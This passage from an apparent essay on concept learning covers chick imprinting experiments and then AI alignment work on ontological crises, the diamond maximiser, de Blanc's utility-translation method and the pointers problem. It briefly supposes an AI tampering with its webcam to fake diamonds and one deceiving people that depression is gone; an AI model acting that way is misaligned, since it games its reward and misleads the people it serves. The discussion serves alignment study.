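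Steven Byrnes, in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022), treats the same puzzle as one of symbol grounding, which means connecting symbols to what they stand for. He thinks of the learned world-model as a huge, unlabelled data structure. Suppose an acquaintance called Rita makes a political remark implying that she thinks he is stupid. A pattern of activity in his cortex represents this, and it has to trigger an inborn desire for admiration, which Byrnes locates in the hypothalamus or brainstem. The genome can't wire those neurons to that circuit, because the pattern depends on what he has learned about Rita, politics and grammar. If he learns the connection instead, the learning process needs a signal that marks the right answers, and we would still have to explain where that signal comes from.

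### A crude detector that trains a predictor

Byrnes suggests that in goslings the signal comes from a simple inborn detector. He offers this hypothesis as practice in thinking about such mechanisms and says he hasn't read the imprinting literature deeply.

The detector would be in the optic tectum, a part of the bird's brain that processes images without learning how. It fires when something roughly like a mother comes into view. During a critical period, which Byrnes puts at 13 to 16 hours after hatching, each firing trains a separate predictor. This predictor takes the gosling's learned visual representations as input, and its connections change until whatever the gosling is looking at produces a high output. After the critical period the connections stop changing, so the output depends on how closely the current view matches what the gosling saw during those few hours.

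The predictor's output travels along a genetically specified route to the circuits that control reward. These circuits then reward the gosling for being near the object and looking at it, and for planning to get near it.

In a simple version of this, let x be the list of numbers describing the activity of the learned visual representation, w the strengths of the predictor's connections, and p = w·x its output. Let d be 1 when the detector fires and 0 when it doesn't. At each moment w changes by η(d − p)x, where the learning rate η is positive during the critical period and zero afterwards. The genome has to specify the detector, the timing of η and the destination of p, but not w, which depends on how this particular gosling's brain has come to encode its mother. This gets round Turner's problem because the output is in the same place in every brain, even though the concept isn't. The moments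 when d = 0 also matter, because without them the predictor could learn to give a high output for the nest and the grass as well.

### Separating the innate preference from the learned one

If this is right, birds should have a crude inborn preference separate from the learned one, and researchers should be able to damage either without damaging the other. Experiments on domestic chicks give good evidence for this.

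Rosa-Salva, Mayer and Vallortigara (2019) measured the inborn preference in *Unlearned visual preferences for the head region in domestic chicks*. They hatched chicks in darkness and kept them there for about two days. Halfway through, they played the chicks rhythmic music, because the preference appears only after some stimulation. The music gives no information about what a hen looks like. They then put each chick in a running wheel between a stuffed hen and a box covered with scrambled pieces of another stuffed hen. Over 30 minutes, ten of the 12 chicks ran further towards the intact hen, one ran further towards the scrambled one, and one ran equally far towards each. On average, 62.6% of a chick's running was towards the intact hen, compared with 50% expected by chance. The chicks had seen nothing before the test, so they couldn't have learned this preference by sight.

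Twelve chicks is a small sample, but other studies have found the same preference. *Newborn chicks show inherited variability in early social predispositions for hen-like stimuli* tested three breeds and found an overall preference for the stuffed hen in the first five minutes. The breeds differed over the whole test, which suggests that genes affect how the preference develops once a chick has started to see.

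The inborn preference is not very specific. In other experiments by Rosa-Salva and colleagues, chicks preferred a stuffed duck with its wings covered to one with its head covered, but showed no such preference with stuffed polecats. According to McCabe, earlier work found that chicks would approach a stuffed polecat, and traced the attraction to the arrangement of eyes and mouth. In *Assessing preferences for adult versus juvenile features in young animals*, Freeland, Emmerson and colleagues (2024) found that newly hatched chicks also approach things that are red and large.

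Johnson, Bolhuis and Horn (1992), in *Predispositions and learning*, tested the two preferences against each other. They exposed chicks to a rotating red box, and later tested them with that box and a rotating stuffed fowl. The chicks' preference for the fowl grew over time. In other tests involving the familiar red object, preferences didn't change over time, so the chicks were probably becoming more attracted to the fowl rather than forgetting the box.

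Brain lesions also separate learned preferences from the inborn one. A small region of the chick's forebrain, the intermediate and medial mesopallium (IMM), appears to store information about the imprinted object. McCabe describes experiments in which damage to the IMM removed learned preferences for coloured boxes and cylinders, but only partly removed the preference for a stuffed fowl. The drug valproic acid has roughly the opposite effect. *Embryonic Exposure to Valproic Acid Impairs Social Predispositions of Newly-Hatched Chicks* reports that exposure before hatching weakened the inborn preference, but that exposed chicks still imprinted on artificial objects about as well as untreated chicks.

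Researchers have created a preference in chicks by stimulating the IMM directly. In an experiment described in *Filial Imprinting* (McCabe, 2026), they gave it trains of electrical pulses for a total of five hours, at either 1.5 or 4.5 pulses a second. The chicks later approached whichever light flashed at the rate they had received. Stimulating two other visual areas of the forebrain didn't have this effect. The researchers had made the chicks pursue a flash rate without first showing it to them, which is close to what we would expect if a fixed motivational system reads from the IMM.

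These experiments show that there are two processes, but they don't establish Byrnes's proposal that one trains the other. The inborn preference might simply bring the chick close to a hen, and the chick might then learn about whatever is in front of it. *Imprinting and Attachment* notes that birds kept alone become familiar even with the walls of their cage, which don't resemble a mother. On the other hand, *Stability and individual variability of social attachment in imprinting* says that chicks develop stronger preferences for objects of a kind they already tend to approach. A training signal from the detector would explain that, but so would the extra time chicks spend looking at attractive objects.

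### Birds that follow boots and boxes

Goslings that hatch away from their mother can imprint on other animals, or on boots and boxes. Chicks imprint on plastic cylinders and computer displays, and 15 minutes of exposure is enough to create a preference. Triggering the bird's mother detector is a proxy for being the mother. The proxy is poor, but it only has to work for a few hours, and in nature the mother is usually the most conspicuous thing around during that time.

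The bird learns to recognise something much more specific than what the detector responds to. McCabe reports that after four 50-minute sessions with a lifelike model hen, chicks could distinguish it from another model with similar plumage. A gosling that has imprinted on its mother therefore won't abandon her for a boot, even if the boot would have satisfied the detector the day before. The gosling uses its proxy only to select a target, unlike the forager, which pursues sweetness for the rest of its life. But if the gosling selects the wrong target, it will pursue that target just as persistently.

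*Maternal and peer imprinting in mallard ducklings* describes ducklings raised together in simulated nests with a stuffed mallard hen and the sound of a hen's calls. In a later choice test, they preferred stuffed ducklings to the stuffed hen. Even ducklings raised alone with the stuffed hen did not respond to her in the test. This suggests that ducklings often imprint visually on their siblings, but it doesn't show that they are indifferent to their mothers, because a stuffed hen doesn't behave like a real one. Rosa-Salva and colleagues point out that imprinting on siblings needn't break up the brood, so there may have been little selection against it.

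The bird also has to learn to recognise an object from different angles. Wood and Wood (2015), in *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition*, found that chicks could recognise the first object they had ever seen from new angles after seeing only three images of it, 15 degrees apart. Simple retina-like processing couldn't account for this. But chicks do need suitable experience. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, chicks that grew up seeing a single virtual object recognised it if it had surfaces, but not if it was a line drawing.

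Chicks seem to seek out some of this experience for themselves. In one experiment described by McCabe, researchers showed chicks a red or yellow object and then let them press a pedal to see either colour. After 15 minutes with the first object, the chicks pressed to see the new colour, but after an hour they chose the familiar one. A brief preference for slightly new sights could lead a chick to look at its mother from several sides. In another experiment, chicks that had seen two objects in rapid alternation, for seven seconds at a time, later took longer to learn to tell them apart than chicks that had seen each for half an hour at a time. The first group had apparently begun to treat the two objects as one. A chick might combine views of its mother in the same way, since a hen turning round also presents different views in quick succession.

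### Freezing the predictor or updating it

In Byrnes's proposal, the predictor stops learning after the critical period. This makes sense because by then it recognises the mother better than the detector does. If the detector kept training the predictor, the detector's errors, such as responding to a passing boot, would make the predictor less accurate.

One commenter on the essay objects that a frozen predictor will become outdated. Three hours isn't long enough to learn everything useful about a mother, including how she sounds and smells. More importantly, the gosling's world-model keeps changing, so the pattern that represents its mother may change even if she doesn't. Suppose that when the gosling sees its mother, the predictor's output is the cosine of the angle by which this pattern has rotated since the predictor was frozen. The output starts at 1 and is still 0.97 after a rotation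 of 15 degrees, but after 75 degrees it is 0.26, and the gosling might not recognise her.

The alternative is to let the predictor train itself. Byrnes considers a rule that updates the predictor towards complete confidence whenever it is more than 95% confident that it is looking at the mother. If we treat the output as confidence, this rule works if the rotation happens in steps of 15 degrees. Each step lowers the output to 0.97, the update brings it back to 1, and after five steps the predictor still recognises the mother. A sudden change of 20 degrees would lower the output to 0.94, so no update would follow.

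But the rule works the same way when the object itself changes, rather than the gosling's representation of it. A series of five birds, each 15 degrees from the last, would leave the gosling attached to a stranger. Byrnes worries that a self-trained predictor might also start responding to patterns in noise. In both cases, nothing independent of the predictor remains to correct it. He suggests that the problem may not arise, because brains forget old learning less readily than artificial networks do, or that the mechanism may switch off in adolescence, when the goose could rely on a general preference for familiar geese.

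Chicks don't fit either model exactly. In experiments reviewed by McCabe, chicks first saw a green or blue ball and later the other one. They preferred the first ball until they had spent a long time with the second, and then their preference reversed. But in a follow-up study, chicks preferred the first object again after three days alone. Chicks can even imprint on a third object. They seem able to form new attachments without erasing the original one.

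A longer first exposure can also make the preference more stable without making it look stronger in an ordinary test. McCabe reports an experiment in which chicks saw a red box or a blue cylinder for either 15 or 60 minutes. The next day, both groups preferred the object they had seen equally strongly. But when the researchers showed them the other object before the test, the preference fell, and it fell more in the chicks trained for only 15 minutes.

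Learning may continue after the critical period ends. *Imprinting and Attachment* describes the end of the period as the point at which the bird can tell familiar things from unfamiliar ones and starts to avoid the unfamiliar ones. If so, the gosling's behaviour may provide some of the protection that Byrnes attributes to freezing. A gosling that stays with its mother and avoids other animals gets most of its new experience from her, so its predictor can keep learning with little risk of drifting to something else. This protection depends on the gosling having a choice, and the researchers who reversed chicks' preferences did so by leaving them with the wrong object for a long time.

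### Fear of spiders and feelings about other people

Byrnes has extended the idea to human emotions in the preprint *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (current version May 2026). His simplest example is the fear of spiders. He proposes that the brainstem has an inborn visual detector for small, skittering things, which reacts to centipedes and harmless spiders but misses a venomous spider that sits still. Yet people also become nervous when someone tells them there is a spider behind them, and a visual detector can't respond to that.

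Byrnes suggests that the detector, as in imprinting, trains a predictor that reads the learned world-model. The predictor comes to associate the fear reaction with the concept of a spider, the word "spider", and perhaps a corner of the basement. Its output can then trigger the reaction without the detector. The predictor could learn the wrong association, so that someone who sees a spider while daydreaming about a singer becomes afraid of the singer. Byrnes thinks attention prevents this, because the detector forces the person's attention onto the spider before the predictor learns anything, and the predictor doesn't learn while the person is only imagining things. This predictor never needs to freeze, because encounters with real spiders keep correcting it.

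Feelings about other people are harder to explain, because there is no simple visual sign of what someone else is feeling. Byrnes starts from the fact that the brain has access to its owner's feelings, so a predictor can learn which patterns in the world-model go with the owner's displeasure. He also proposes an inborn signal, trained by crude detectors for faces, voices and ways of walking, that switches on when a person is thinking about another human being.

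Suppose I look at my colleague Zoe. The signal switches on, and for a fraction of a second my brain stops attending to my own body. The part of my world-model that represents feelings then settles on whatever fits the rest of my thoughts, which are about Zoe. If she seems upset, the displeasure predictor responds, and because the signal is on, the older parts of my brain treat the displeasure as hers. Her displeasure feels bad to me if they have classed her as a friend, and good if they have classed her as an enemy. Byrnes calls this a compassion / spite circuit. He thinks it also makes people want to be liked, because it responds strongly to eye contact, and someone who makes eye contact with me is usually thinking about me.

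In this account, the genome only has to specify the location of the displeasure predictor, whose meaning was fixed when it was trained on my own feelings, and not the location of the concept "Zoe is upset". This also limits what such an instinct can respond to. If I realise that Zoe is looking at a saxophone, the brainstem can't use this information, because it has no inborn signal for saxophones. Byrnes therefore expects social instincts to respond directly only to what other people seem to feel, not to what they see or think.

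He is very confident about the inborn detectors and the predictors, but calls his specific examples of social instincts speculative and oversimplified at best. He hasn't identified the neurons that would carry most of the signals. He cites experiments in which rats freed trapped companions, but only those they were friendly with. He admits there could be a simpler explanation, such as an inborn liking for the squeaks of a happy rat. The chick experiments are better evidence for the general approach because researchers could control everything the animals had seen.

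### Stored examples and proxy matching

A genome might avoid this problem by storing examples of the concept it needs, such as something like a picture of a hen. The brain could then look for whichever learned concept responded to the picture. The chick's preference for a certain arrangement of eyes and mouth is arguably a small stored example, but the arrangement fits hens, ducks and polecats, and many different concepts would respond to it. A larger set of examples would narrow them down, but the chick can get much better examples by looking at its mother, and the crude detector is enough to pick those out.

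Stored examples seem even less useful for a concept such as being cheated. No picture or sound is common to all cases of cheating, so an example would have to describe a situation in the terms of the person's world-model. Those terms are learned and differ from person to person, so the genome can't store an example in them, for the same reason it can't store the concept's address.

Jacob Cannell, replying to Turner, argues that evolution solved the problem many times through what he calls proxy matching. A genome specifies a simple circuit whose activity correlates with that of the right learned circuit during some early phase of development, and the learned circuit gradually takes over. The simple circuit only has to distinguish the mature concept from the alternatives available at the time, which for a newly hatched chick are few.

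Cannell regards imprinting as the best-understood case and thinks sexual attraction develops in a similar way, from inborn responses to faces, body shapes and other cues. Arousal at drawings of people would then be equivalent to a young bird following a boot. He suggests that jealousy needs two stages. Attraction first fixes a person's attention on someone, and inborn responses to smiles, touch and tone of voice then help to identify the thought that the other person is attracted to someone else. Cannell acknowledges that the method is reliable only if the early environment is reasonably normal.

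Turner doesn't think this answers his argument. Imprinting depends on things a bird can see, so the genome had access to them from the start. He says he can't think of a simple proxy for a concept like being cheated that would be reliable enough to explain why people care so much about punishing cheats. Another critic replies that the genome had access to more than the senses. Animals had circuits for hunger, fear and anger long before they had a cortex, and the cortex learned partly by predicting what those circuits would do. The thought of a dangerous-looking man with a weapon is therefore connected to fear from the time it forms. Turner accepts that some of this probably happens, but asks for evidence that it gives the genome access to abstract concepts.

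They disagree partly about what would count as a solution. Turner is probably right that no genome contains a ready-made detector for the adult concept of a mother, and nothing in the chick experiments requires one. But the experiments show that an animal can come to pursue a particular thing it had no concept of at hatching. The genome only had to supply a rough sensory cue and a way of learning from it. It is much less clear whether the same method could work for a concept with no sensory cue of its own. Cannell suggests that it could in the case of jealousy, with one learned attachment used to establish the next, but he offers this account only as plausible, and nobody has separated its stages by experiment as researchers have with chicks.

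## A diamond maximiser whose physics changes

A gosling learns what to follow from a crude cue and a few hours of looking. Programmers can try to specify a machine's goal exactly, but they have to define it in the terms of some world-model, and a machine that keeps learning may replace that model with one in which those terms no longer apply. Peter de Blanc calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). Ontology identification is the wider problem of getting a machine to find the intended things in whatever model it comes to use.

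### A machine that counts carbon atoms

In *Diamond maximizer* (2015), an article for Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI alignment, Eliezer Yudkowsky asks how to specify a machine that would make as much diamond as possible. He chose diamond because the amount of it seems to have an exact definition, the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. The programmers therefore don't have to explain anything as complicated as human values. He also assumes that the machine has unlimited computing power, runs on hardware that nothing in the world can interfere with, and meets no other machines like itself.

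Arbital's companion article, *Ontology identification problem*, points out that the programmers could still lack two kinds of knowledge. They might not know what diamonds ultimately consist of, since physics may have further layers to discover. Or they might know what diamonds are but not how the machine's model represents them. Engineers face the same difficulty when they try to locate a concept in a real network.

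An obvious starting point is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal learner. AIXI considers every computer program that might be turning its actions into the observations and rewards it receives. It gives more weight to the programs that predict well, and chooses the actions that they predict will bring the most reward. But the programmers understand only these programs' inputs and outputs. One program might contain a model of every atom on Earth, but the programmers would have no general rule for finding the number of diamonds in it. They could reward AIXI for seeing diamonds through its webcam, but then it might build a device that takes over the webcam and shows AIXI pictures of diamonds.

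De Blanc also considers a goal that refers only to the machine's inputs. Such a goal would survive any change of ontology, because the set of possible inputs stays the same. He rejects it because the programmers care about what happens in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for that.

So the programmers might restrict the machine to hypotheses that they can read. In this version, which Arbital calls AIXI-atomic, the programmers know the physics of about 1900, which includes atoms but not nuclei. Every hypothesis h is a universe of indivisible atoms. Each atom has a number for its element (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The programmers also supply a rule for working out what the webcam would show in each universe. To measure the amount of diamond, the machine counts the atoms numbered 6 whose lists contain exactly four other atoms numbered 6.

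Let D(h, a) be this count if the machine takes action a in universe h. The machine chooses the action that maximises the sum, over all h, of P(h)·D(h, a), where P(h) is the probability of h given its observations. If the world consisted of indivisible atoms, this machine would presumably make a lot of diamond.

### After the discovery of nuclei

Suppose the machine's experiments begin to show the effects of nuclear and quantum physics. We would expect a sensible machine to conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and to carry on making diamond. AIXI-atomic can't do this because all its hypotheses are built from indivisible atoms. According to Arbital, the simplest explanation left is an enormous computer, made of such atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls what the webcam shows.

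The machine then tries to make diamond in the universe that contains this computer. It assigns no value to the diamonds around it, because it takes them to be patterns in the computer's memory. It isn't obvious what the machine would do next, but it has no reason to turn our carbon into diamond.

Letting the machine believe in quarks wouldn't help if its utility function still counted only indivisible carbon atoms. Let p be the probability it gives to universes of indivisible atoms, and let c be the utility it gives to every universe of quarks. If its actions don't affect p, the expected utility of an action is (1 − p)c + p·E, where E is the amount of diamond it expects from that action in a universe of indivisible atoms. The first term is the same for every action, so the machine would choose the action with the highest E, even if it gave universes of indivisible atoms a probability of only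 one in a billion.

Its goal therefore still has a definite meaning, but nothing in our world satisfies it. The forager had a different problem, since its world-model treated two different worlds as the same. This machine could have an excellent model of the world and still fail, because nobody has specified how the goal applies to it.

### Carbon-14

Arbital uses the term "utility rebinding" for redefining a goal in terms of a new model, and reports that nobody had proposed a formula for it. Isotopes show why a formula is hard to find. The old model had one kind of carbon atom. In the new model, atoms with six protons can have different numbers of neutrons. Most have six (carbon-12), but a few have eight (carbon-14). Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds as carbon-12, but it is heavier and slowly decays into nitrogen.

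Should the machine count a diamond made of carbon-14? In the old model, atoms with the number 6 had a certain chemical behaviour and lasted for ever. Carbon-14 behaves the same way chemically, but it decays. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* defines a carbon atom as a nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons, so carbon-14 counts. That is a reasonable choice, but only someone who already knew about neutrons could have made it.

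Arbital compares this with the question of how much to care about chimpanzees. People used to think of minds as whole human minds, and then learned that minds have parts. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours, but with a smaller frontal cortex and no recursive language. We could know every fact about their brains and still have to decide how much their lives matter. Redefining a person in terms of brain regions and abilities would settle that question, perhaps without anyone noticing that it was a decision about values. Arbital suggests separating two problems: how to carry the goal over to at least the ordinary cases, such as carbon-12, and how the machine could recognise a borderline case and ask about it.

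### Attempts to keep the goal attached

Programmers today could define diamond in terms of quantum fields, but physicists have known about these for only about a century, and there may be something more fundamental. The machine could also lose track of diamonds without any new physics. A realistic machine would model an aeroplane in terms of wings, and would model atoms only when doing chemistry. If it found a more efficient way to represent diamonds, a utility function written for the old representation would stop working. According to Arbital, this is likely to happen long before a machine makes discoveries in physics.

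The machine could ask its programmers whenever it was unsure, but it would need a definition of them. If that definition described them as beings built from carbon atoms, the machine might search its new model and find only quantum fields. Defining them as whoever types on a particular keyboard would avoid this problem, but the machine would then be relying on its inputs again.

Arbital's more promising idea is to restrict the machine to hypotheses in a language that is both readable and very general, such as dynamic Bayesian networks, which describe how a set of variables affect each other from one moment to the next. With such a network, the programmers could at least refer to whatever caused a picture. They would hope that the best model of the world already had a category for diamond and that they knew how to find it. But a language that can describe almost anything can also describe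 a computer running some other program. The best network might turn out to be a simulation of that program, with diamonds represented somewhere inside it, much as AIXI-atomic ended up with quantum physics inside a computer.

If the language did work, the programmers could search the model for a structure that fits a description. Arbital's example describes a carbon atom in diamond as a thing with six smaller things of each of three kinds, which shares some of them with four similar things arranged in a tetrahedron. The machine would repeat the search whenever its model changed. The programmers would have to guess how the model will represent an atom, and the search might find several matches or none. The description also settles the isotope question differently from the definition in "Diamond maximizer". It requires six neutrons as well as six protons and six electrons, so it excludes carbon-14.

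One commenter on the article thinks the whole problem is an artefact of the example. Diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write the definition directly into the machine's model, which everyone agrees wouldn't work for human values. A machine that had learned from experience what a programmer is could use the same learning process after its physics changed. Its beliefs about what "programmer" refers to would adjust along with its other beliefs, and might even help it interpret the new physics. This seems a good answer to the worry that the machine couldn't identify its programmers in a model made of quantum fields, but it is less clearly an answer for diamond. A machine that learned the concept from examples could keep recognising ordinary diamonds, but if none of the examples included carbon-14, it couldn't learn from them whether carbon-14 counts. Someone would also have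 to connect the learned concept to the machine's goal. The commenter accepts that getting machines to care about things in the world is a real problem, but finds this a strange way to describe it.

### De Blanc's maps between models

De Blanc proposes a procedure for simple models with a finite number of states. At each step the agent takes an action x, the world moves to a new hidden state, and the agent observes something that depends on that state. A matrix T^x gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state after action x, and a matrix A gives the probability of each observation in each state. Subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models.

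To carry the utilities across, de Blanc uses a map φ from the new model to the old one. For each new state j, φ gives the probability φ(i, j) that it corresponds to old state i. The utility of j is then the average of the old utilities, weighted by these probabilities:

U_1(j) = Σ_i φ(i, j)·U_0(i)

Suppose the old model has two states, "diamond" with utility 1 and "not diamond" with utility 0. The new model has three: carbon-12 diamond, carbon-14 diamond and graphite. If they map to the old "diamond" with probabilities 1, 0.5 and 0, their utilities are 1, 0.5 and 0. The machine would be indifferent between making carbon-14 diamond for certain and tossing a coin to decide between carbon-12 diamond and graphite.

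The difficult part is choosing φ. De Blanc wants it to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. It should match the models exactly if they have the same structure, and almost exactly if they have almost the same structure. He therefore adds a second map, φ⁻¹, from the old model to the new one, and looks for the pair that best allows each model to simulate the other. (Despite its name, φ⁻¹ needn't be a true inverse.) If we translate a state of the new model into the old one, apply an action there and translate the result back, we should get something close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also lead to similar observations.

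De Blanc measures the errors by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when a predicted distribution matches the true one and grows as the prediction gets worse. If the true outcome is certain, the divergence is minus the logarithm of the probability that the prediction gave to it. Writing D for the sum of these divergences over all the columns of a matrix, the procedure chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to minimise

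Σ_x D(T_1^x ‖ φ⁻¹T_0^xφ) + D(A_1 ‖ A_0φ) + Σ_x D(T_0^x ‖ φT_1^xφ⁻¹) + D(A_0 ‖ A_1φ⁻¹).

In de Blanc's paper, each of the formula's two observation terms has an extra factor that doesn't fit the matrix dimensions. The version above follows his explanation in words instead.

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right and see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc ran a search program ten times from random starting points, and the best map it found matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one. The second of the five squares corresponded to the second of the four, and the fourth to the third. The middle square, which has no counterpart, corresponded to the old second and third squares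 with a probability of about one half each. The new utilities are therefore 1 for the right end and 0 for every other square, as we would expect.

The map is less successful in the middle of the corridor. An agent that moves right from the middle square always reaches the fourth. To predict this through the old model, we split the probability equally between the old second and third squares, move right, and translate back. With de Blanc's numbers, this gives only a 36% probability for the fourth square, about 50% for the right end and 14% for the middle square. The error adds about 1.02 to the total (using natural logarithms). No map could remove every error of this kind, because a corridor of four squares can't behave exactly like one of five.

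### What the method leaves arbitrary

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and presents it as a way to open the discussion. The method needs both models in full, as lists of states. It also assumes that the agent's possible actions and observations stay the same, and it doesn't cover new models that divide time into shorter steps or use continuous quantities. The calculation would be impractical for large models, and even in the corridor the search sometimes stopped at solutions that weren't the best.

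Another researcher could also make some of the choices in the formula differently. The formula weights every state equally, so an error about a square the agent never visits matters as much as an error about its goal. Different weights might produce a different map, and therefore different utilities.

Suppose the agent's goal in the corridor example had instead been to stand on the third of the four squares. With the same map, the middle square of the new corridor gets a utility of about 0.5 and the fourth gets 1, so the agent goes to the fourth. This is right if the programmers meant "one step from the right end", but wrong if they meant "third from the left". Both descriptions fit the same square in the old corridor, and nothing in the two models shows which one the programmers meant.

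The method can't help when two old states behave identically but have different values. Suppose the old model distinguishes real diamonds from perfect imitations, although no action or observation ever reveals the difference. Swapping the two in φ and φ⁻¹ leaves every term in the formula unchanged, so for any map that carries the utilities across correctly, another scores equally well but makes the machine prefer the imitations. This follows from de Blanc's requirement that only the structure of the models should matter.

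A utility of 0.5 for carbon-14 diamond is also hard to interpret. It resembles a measure of uncertainty even though the machine knows exactly what the atoms are and no experiment would move the number towards 1 or 0. De Blanc notes that he has separated uncertainty about which model is correct from uncertainty about the state of the world within a model. He suggests that it might be better to use a single model in which only some states have utilities, and have the agent work out the rest.

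Another proposal is to start with a deliberately incomplete model that describes the world in the goal's terms, and to consider only detailed hypotheses that come with an interpretation in those terms. A hypothesis about nuclei would then have to include a rule for which nuclei count as carbon. The goal would apply to every hypothesis, so a change in the machine's physics would never suddenly leave its goal undefined. But two hypotheses could agree about all of physics and differ only in whether carbon-14 counts as carbon, and no observation could decide between them.

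### Valuing hidden variables

De Blanc's agent has to translate its own goal. Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* raises the same difficulty for an AI that is trying to help a person and has a better model of the world than they do.

Wentworth represents the person as having a causal model with variables X and acting to maximise the expected value of a utility function u(X). Most of these variables are latent, so the person infers them rather than observing them. For example, we see patterns of light and infer that there are trees, cars and other people. Our values mostly concern these inferred things. We want our friends to be happy, not just to look happy. We can hope that a friend who disappeared ten years ago is living a good life, even if we will never find out. So u depends on the true values of the latent variables, not on the person's estimates of them.

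But latent variables belong to a particular model. Wentworth defines the pointers problem as the question of which variables, if any, in the world or in another model correspond to the latent variables in the person's model, and what that correspondence means. If the AI uses the person's model, it will make the person's mistakes, but if it uses its own, u may have nothing to apply to. Asking the person to rank the AI's possible actions doesn't avoid this. Someone from the Middle Ages couldn't sensibly rank plans that involved genetic engineering, because they couldn't understand the plans using their own model.

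Watching what people do wouldn't be enough either. Their choices depend on their estimates, so an AI can't tell from those choices what people would want if the estimates were wrong. The choices also don't show how much people value the happiness of strangers they can't affect.

Wentworth doesn't think the problem is hopeless. The concept of a tree refers to a pattern that occurs all over the Earth, and examining one tree tells us something about others. An alien with a very different model could discover this pattern too, because it is useful for prediction. By contrast, the concept of a perpetual motion machine probably has no counterpart in the world.

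Many human concepts may fall somewhere between these two. Abram Demski, in a follow-up also called *The Pointers Problem*, gives the example of depression. Many psychologists think depression is a set of problems that reinforce each other, although we talk about it as one hidden thing that causes a person's symptoms. Imagine that people who can't understand the more detailed account want an AI to get rid of depression, and that the AI models every link between the problems but has no variable for depression. The AI could deceive them if it aims to convince them that depression is gone, and if it instead adopts their simpler model, it gives up the knowledge that would have made it useful.

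### Someone who cares about ghosts

Wentworth asks what an AI should do for a person who values the happiness of ghosts when ghosts don't exist. An easy answer is that the AI needn't do anything, since no ghosts are unhappy. Demski thinks this misses the point, and makes the example harder in stages.

Suppose a woman and almost everyone she knows try to please the ghosts of their ancestors. This is how they explain why people should be honest, work hard and not murder their relatives. Then she learns that there are no ghosts. Even this needn't be a problem for the AI, because her beliefs may already determine how she would respond, and the AI could learn that from her. The difficulty arises if she wouldn't know what to do. She would eventually settle on something, but she doesn't trust now that it would be good.

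Demski describes three ways she could react. She could drop the explanations and keep her values, still thinking that lying and murder are wrong. She could give up everything she had justified by referring to ghosts, including truth, family and hard work, and keep only the rest, such as physical pleasure, beauty and dancing. Or she could go through her values one by one, trying to work out which she would have held anyway and which the belief in ghosts had distorted.

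Suppose a woman values the happiness of her ancestors' ghosts and believes that unhappy ghosts ruin the harvest. If she stops believing in ghosts, de Blanc's method might have her value good harvests as she once valued her ancestors' happiness, because a map that preserves the models' predictions would probably match bad harvests in the new model with unhappy ghosts in the old one. This is a good translation by de Blanc's measure, but it is hard to imagine her accepting it.

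One critic doubts that cases like this are common. Most of a person's motives don't depend on ghosts, even if the person explains them in terms of ghosts, so someone who loves her family will go on protecting it after she stops believing in them. This may well be true of most people, and physics students don't usually change their taste in art after a course on quantum mechanics. But people who lose their belief in God sometimes change their lives a great deal, and a machine whose only goal is to make diamond has no other motives to fall back on.

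### Whether there is one correct translation

De Blanc's approach treats the right translation as a fact about the two models. Wentworth is sympathetic to this view. He expects there is a general method for finding which variables correspond, provided the method can report failure in cases like the ghosts instead of returning a wrong answer. He accepts that the method wouldn't settle what to do in those cases.

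Demski thinks translation is close to the right idea but not quite right. There may be no good translation, in which case the AI should recognise this rather than use the least bad one. More importantly, he sees no strong reason why the person who needs help would want a translation at all. She would want the AI to judge depression accurately, by her own standards of accuracy. She might trust a psychiatrist who won a Nobel prize for a new theory of depression to judge how depressed people are better than she could, even if she couldn't follow the theory. She could likewise come to believe that the AI's estimates are more accurate than her own. Demski's standard is that she expects the AI's estimates to agree with the truth. If they only had to agree with her own estimates, the AI could meet the standard by misleading her.

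Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* offers a general rule, but as a claim about what we should do: if X turns out to consist of Y, we should by default feel about Y as we felt about X. Suppose people valued warmth for its own sake and then learned that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Under this rule, they should conclude that heat is real and consists of moving particles, and go on valuing it, rather than despair because the universe contains no real heat. The article concedes that someone who stopped caring about warmth altogether would be just as consistent, but argues that it would be strange to demand that the basic level of physics match the concepts we were born with, and to care about nothing if it doesn't.

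This rule works well for heat, and under it the diamond maximiser would care about carbon nuclei. It gives less guidance when the old concept covered several things. If people had valued the heat of chilli peppers and the heat of a fire as one kind of warmth, they might decide to value both or change their minds about the peppers.

*Science-informed normativity* (2022) considers two people who come to accept the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument that personal identity is a matter of degree. One is an egoist who cares only about his own pleasure, and the other is a utilitarian who cares about everyone's. Neither can now think of himself as having exactly one future self. According to the paper, little changes for the utilitarian, but a reasonable egoist begins to care somewhat about people who are partly him. A single translation could produce both results, so the right translation need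 not depend on a person's values. Suppose it matches a certain future person to "me" with probability 0.6 and to "someone else" with probability 0.4. The egoist used to give his own pleasure a value of 1 and other people's 0, so he now gives this person's pleasure 0.6. The utilitarian gave both a value of 1, so he gives this person's pleasure 1.

Carbon-14 is a better test. Suppose two collectors in 1900 both value every diamond at 1 and everything else at 0, one because diamonds last for ever and the other because of how their atoms are bonded. When they learn that half of any piece of carbon-14 turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years, the first no longer wants a carbon-14 diamond and the second still does. Both collectors had the same old model and the same utilities over its states, and both now have the same new model, so no method that uses only the models and the old utilities can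 give both of them what they want.

Perhaps the first collector had always valued permanence. But the old model contained no diamonds that decayed, so this made no difference to the values he gave its states. To translate his values correctly, someone would have to know why he liked diamonds, or ask him.

The structure of the models still rules out most translations. Neither collector would accept graphite as the new meaning of "diamond", and a method like de Blanc's could probably exclude it. The models leave open only the cases that the old concept never had to distinguish, and in those cases the answer seems to depend on the person. The collectors can answer because they have reasons for liking diamonds as well as a definition. The diamond maximiser has only the definition, so its programmers would also have to supply the reasons, or a way for it to learn them.

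## Language models that learn concepts before motives

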